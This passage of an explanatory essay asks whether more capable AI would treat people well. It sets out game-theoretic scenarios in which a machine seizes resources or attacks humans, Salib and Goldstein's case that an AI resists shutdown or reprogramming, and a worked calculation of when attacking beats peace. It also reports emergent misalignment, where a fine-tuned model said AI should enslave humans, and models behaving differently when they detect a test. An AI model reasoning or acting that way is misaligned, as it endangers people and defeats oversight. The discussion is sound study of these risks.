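Once the machine can get as much zinc without people as it gets by taxing them, it does best to take everything, however patient it is. Patience could even make matters worse, because only a patient machine would build mines that take twenty years to return the investment. Thompson's three conditions therefore depend on a fourth, that people go on producing something the machine can't get more easily elsewhere.

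Thompson defends this assumption by appealing to comparative advantage, the principle that someone who is worse at everything can still have something worth selling. Suppose the machine could spend an hour either making 100 kilograms of zinc or designing a spacecraft, and the design work is worth 100,000 to it. Making the zinc would then mean giving up design work worth 1,000 for each kilogram. A person who makes one kilogram an hour is a hundred times slower, but the machine would still gain by buying her zinc for 50 a kilogram.

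The argument shows that she can sell her zinc at some price, but that price may be too low to live on. If the machine can build a simple robot that makes zinc for 1 a kilogram, it won't pay her more than 1. Something like this happened to Fox's horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. Horses could still pull as much, but tractors did the work more cheaply, and farmers wanted the land that had grown the horses' feed. Similarly, people live on land that a machine could cover with solar panels.

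Thompson briefly considers a superintelligence that needs nothing from humans. He thinks it would have little reason to steal, but its activities might harm people as a by-product, as pollution does. People could then offer it something in exchange for doing less harm, if they could agree on terms and enforce them. It is hard to see what they could offer, since the machine may want nothing they have or may take what it wants.

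### Law instead of shared values

The economist Robin Hanson argued in a 2009 blog post, *Prefer Law to Values*, that we should care more about whether machines share our laws than whether they share our values. He compared choosing a future with far more capable machines to choosing a country to retire to. A retired person has few skills to sell and can live on what she owns, so she mainly wants a place that respects her property. Hanson thought we could prosper in a world we found very strange if the machines kept the peace with us by the same law they used among themselves.

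This is a better basis for hope than our skill at making zinc, because the machines would need a law for their own purposes. A machine that saw others rob humans without consequences might begin to worry that its own savings could be stolen too.

But a society can keep the law among its stronger members and break it when dealing with everyone else, as it would with Hume's weaker creatures. The Cherokee had treaties with the United States, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in their territory. The government drove them out in 1838 anyway, and the white settlers who took the land kept respecting each other's title deeds. Retired people are also safer than humans would be among more intelligent machines, because most workers have parents and expect to grow old, while no machine expects to become human.

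In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AI systems legal rights. They think current law traps humans and human-level AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma. An AI system belongs to the company that built it. If its goals overlap with the company's by 40% and a replacement's would overlap by 80%, the company will want to switch it off or reprogram it. Either would stop the system from pursuing its goals, so it has reason to resist, which gives people more reason to overpower it. Each side does best to attack decisively, whatever the other does, though both would be better off at peace.

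Threats don't help much here. A machine that already expects people to switch it off loses nothing more by breaking the law, much as Bentham's rapist faces no extra punishment for killing the witness. Thompson's first case avoids this problem only because people will leave his machine alone if it buys its zinc. Salib and Goldstein also reject a simple right not to be switched off, because people couldn't credibly promise to respect it as machines became more capable, and because it would benefit the machines only at people's expense.

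Instead, they would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations can. A machine might sell a cure for a cancer in return for computing power to use as it liked. No court could enforce a treaty in which humans and AI systems promised not to destroy each other, because the side that was destroyed couldn't sue. But courts could enforce billions of small bargains, and each side would then have future trade to lose. Such rights would also make penalties possible, since a machine that can't own money can't pay a fine.

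Salib and Goldstein say that these rights would not solve every problem. Their argument also relies on comparative advantage, but they claim only that people will have something to sell for longer than many expect, not that they always will.

The rights could also help a machine grow strong enough not to need them. Suppose trade with people is worth 5 a year to it and its discount factor is 0.95, which makes peace worth 100. If it attacked, it would gain 150 by winning and nothing by losing, so it does better to keep the peace unless its chance of winning is above two-thirds. If trade grew to 8 a year, peace would be worth 160, and attacking would never be better. But if human work lost its value and trade fell to 3 a year, attacking would be better whenever its chance of winning was above 40%.

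## Do more capable AI systems behave better?

Nobody has built the superintelligence that Bostrom and Thompson write about, but researchers can compare how more and less capable existing AI systems behave. Most of these comparisons use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model learns to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, and its makers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions.

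### Whom should the car hit?

In the Moral Machine experiment, people around the world made 40 million choices about a self-driving car that can't avoid an accident. It might have to hit either an old man who is crossing legally or two children who are crossing against the lights. Researchers then calculated how much each of nine features, such as age, number and species, affects whom people would spare. People score about 0.6 on species, for example, which means that a character's chance of survival is about 60 percentage points higher if it is a human than if it is a pet. A language model can make the same choices and get its own nine scores. Its distance from people is

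D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

where each m is one of the model's scores and each h is the matching human score. A model with exactly the human scores has a distance of 0.

In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024) put such dilemmas to 52 models. Larger open models tended to give answers closer to people's. Meta's Llama models with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) had distances of 0.7 to 0.8 from people's answers, while those with 1 to 3 billion had distances of 1.2 to 1.5. But newer versions weren't reliably closer. The 8-billion-parameter model's distance rose from 0.8 to 1.6 when Meta updated Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, and OpenAI's GPT-4o was further from people than the older GPT-4.

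*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) extended the comparison to 75 model configurations, the largest with a trillion parameters. The distance from people's judgments was proportional to model size to the power of −0.10, so a tenfold increase in size cut it by about 21%, and halving it would take a model about a thousand times larger. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, were also closer to people's judgments. Takemoto's estimates imply that reasoning shortened the distance by about 30% for a model with a billion parameters, but by only 9% for one with 100 billion.

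Agreeing with people doesn't make a model's answers right. On average, people in the experiment preferred to spare fit people over overweight ones and high-status people over low-status ones. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus leaned the other way on both, and going by rounded scores, these two differences account for more than half of its squared distance from people. Anyone who thinks that status shouldn't decide who lives would also score as further from the average. The experiment also measures only models' answers about imaginary crashes, so it is much better evidence of whether they know what people think is right than of how they would act.

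### Reasoning and generosity

Economic games come a little closer to measuring conduct, because a model has to give up points to help others. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, had models play several games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. In the public goods game, each of four players has 100 points to keep or contribute. The experimenters double every contribution and split it equally among all four players, so a player who contributes 100 points gets back 50, and each of the others also gets 50. Each player ends up with 200 points if everyone contributes and 100 if nobody does.

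The table shows how often each model cooperated in 100 single-round trials, without and with extended reasoning.

| Models compared | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 | 95, then 16 | 96, then 20 |
| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 96, then 3 | 100, then 2 |
| DeepSeek's V3 and R1 | 3, then 0 | 23, then 0 |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet without and with extended thinking | 100, then 96 | 99, then 93 |

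GPT-4o and o1 differ in more than how long they reason, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. But Li and Shirado also told GPT-4o to write out its reasoning in steps before choosing. With fifteen steps, it cooperated 33% of the time in the public goods game, down from 96%. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also cut cooperation by more than half. Because the model was the same throughout, these results are better evidence that reasoning reduced cooperation.

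In a single round, a purely self-interested player does best by keeping the points, so o1's choices were prudent, like those of the higher-scoring players in Kanazawa and Fontaine's one-round experiment. A model may also treat the question as a game theory exercise, where the textbook answer is to defect. Li and Shirado suggest another explanation, that some of the reasoning techniques go back to programs for poker, where one player can win only what another loses.

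Prudence explains less of what happened when groups of four played ten rounds, knowing only that future interactions were uncertain. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, but GPT-4o then cooperated less, and groups with more o1 players earned less overall. Unlike the higher-scoring students in Proto and colleagues' repeated games, o1 mostly didn't learn to avoid this outcome.

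### When models can choose to have sanctions

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, added enforcement to a public goods game. Seven copies of a model played fifteen rounds, and each copy started every round with 20 tokens. Contributions grew by 60% before the group shared them. In every round, each copy chose between a group without sanctions and a group whose members could spend one token to take three tokens from another member or give another member one. The team copied the design from an earlier experiment with people, and the top row shows the results of that experiment.

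| Player | Average contribution out of 20 | Chose the group with sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% by the end |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 9.3 | 43% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% |

Unlike Llama and GPT-4o, the o1 and o3 models reason at length before they answer. In one round without sanctions, o1-mini wrote that nothing enforced cooperation and that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". This is what the enforcement argument predicts of a self-interested agent that nobody can punish, though a model's written reasoning may not have determined its choice.

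Among the three versions of o3-mini, contributions rose with reasoning effort, although the paper's title suggests that reasoning corrupts. That is weak evidence too, because the team could afford only one run at high effort. In that run, the copies earned an average of 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished anyone, probably because they spent too much on punishing each other. People in the original experiment also punished more often than they rewarded, whereas Llama and GPT-4o almost never punished anyone and sustained cooperation mainly with rewards.

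Later work also suggests that reasoning does not only make models more selfish. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that reasoning models gave more weight to the other player's strategy when deciding whether to cooperate. It gives preliminary evidence that they were also better at distinguishing dilemmas that look alike but have different payoffs. A player who can distinguish them may cooperate less in one game and more in another, so the average cooperation rate over a few games could fail to show the improvement.

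*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested models on a task in which they lost nothing by sharing information. OpenAI's o3 still treated the information as something to trade, and wrote that one item would be "a great bargaining chip". GPT-4.1-mini hardly bargained, but did badly because it wasn't competent enough at the task. A more capable model might therefore be more helpful in one team and less helpful in another, depending on what had been holding each team back.

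### What training contributes

Two models of different ability usually differ in their training as well. After a model has learned to predict text, companies commonly have people compare its answers, then adjust it to produce more of the kind those people preferred. Companies also search for harmful behaviour and train against it. Myers and Everett argue that this work largely explains why more capable models agree more with human moral judgements. On their view, an equally capable model without such training, or with its safety training removed, would not show the same agreement.

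They didn't test this, and Takemoto's data can't settle it. He preferred models trained to follow instructions, because models without that training often give unreliable answers. So he couldn't compare large and small models that had only learned to predict text. He found that release date made no difference once he accounted for model size, which is weak evidence against the idea that better training methods explain the trend. But 95% of his models came out in 2024 or 2025, and a company may put more safety work into its largest model than into a small one it releases the same day.

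Comparisons between companies give the training explanation more support. According to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), leading models performed similarly in games that test strategic skill, such as auctions. In cooperation, Anthropic's four leading models scored between 69.0% and 71.5%, while OpenAI's two newest small models scored between 1.5% and 6.3%. Differences between companies explained more of the variation in cooperation than model size, generation or the ability to reason at length. If cooperation came mainly from intelligence, models with similar strategic skill should not differ so much.

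In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, or trained the finished model further, on 6,000 examples of answers that supplied computer code with security flaws and didn't mention the flaws. The examples contained nothing about ethics. Yet when the team asked the new version about unrelated subjects, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. It did this about 20% of the time on a chosen set of questions, while the original GPT-4o never did. A version trained on examples in which users asked for insecure code for a security class didn't show this behaviour.

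This result is a problem for Railton's suggestion that an ethical sense would be hard to remove without damaging the rest of a system's intelligence. Training on a few thousand examples removed much of the model's ethical sense, but it could still hold a conversation and write code. The result fits another part of his view better, since a model's behaviour on one subject does seem to be connected with its behaviour on others. But that connection helps anyone training a model, whether they want it to behave well or badly.

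Models also sometimes behave differently when they identify a situation as a test, so good results may overstate how well they behave elsewhere. Most of the models in these experiments are much less capable than current ones, which may behave better or worse.

### Why people trust a clever machine

People tend to expect more intelligent machines to behave better. Myers and Everett report nine studies, with preregistered hypotheses, in which they asked 3,895 people about humans and machines of different intelligence. In one study, participants read that experts had rated either a man named Tom or a machine called OmegaAI as extremely high or very low in intelligence. The difference in intelligence explained about 11% of the variation in how moral participants expected Tom or the machine to be.

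Later studies separated moral competence, such as understanding norms and predicting harm, from moral motivation, such as wanting to avoid harm and be fair. The table shows how far average ratings moved on a seven-point scale in the study where some participants read about the pill that raised Tom's intelligence and others read about a breakthrough that raised OmegaAI's.

| | Tom | OmegaAI |
|---|---|---|
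| Moral competence | +2.4 | +2.5 |
| Moral motivation | +0.8 | +1.8 |
| Trustworthiness | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| Danger | +0.5 | −0.4 |

Greater intelligence made people trust the machine much more, but it raised their trust in Tom only slightly, and that rise could be due to chance. Myers and Everett suggest that people can easily imagine a clever man who is cruel, but think a machine that behaves badly just doesn't understand morality, which more intelligence would fix. But a machine making paperclips could do great harm without being cruel or misunderstanding morality.

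The fall in perceived danger was small, and other studies in the series found a rise or no change. People can evidently trust a machine more while still thinking it could do more damage. Participants also said directly how much they expected greater intelligence to change Tom or OmegaAI. Those who expected a larger gain in moral motivation also expected a larger gain in trustworthiness, but an expected gain in competence alone didn't have this effect.

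So people's trust depends largely on the machine's motives, which we learn least about from the experiments on language models. Takemoto's results give some reason to expect a more capable model to know more about human morality, but much less reason to expect it to care. Myers and Everett worry that people who credit intelligence for a model's good behaviour will see less need for safety training, and so put less pressure on companies and governments to pay for it. Their participants, who were mostly British, judged imaginary machines, so we don't know how far they would trust a real one with their savings.
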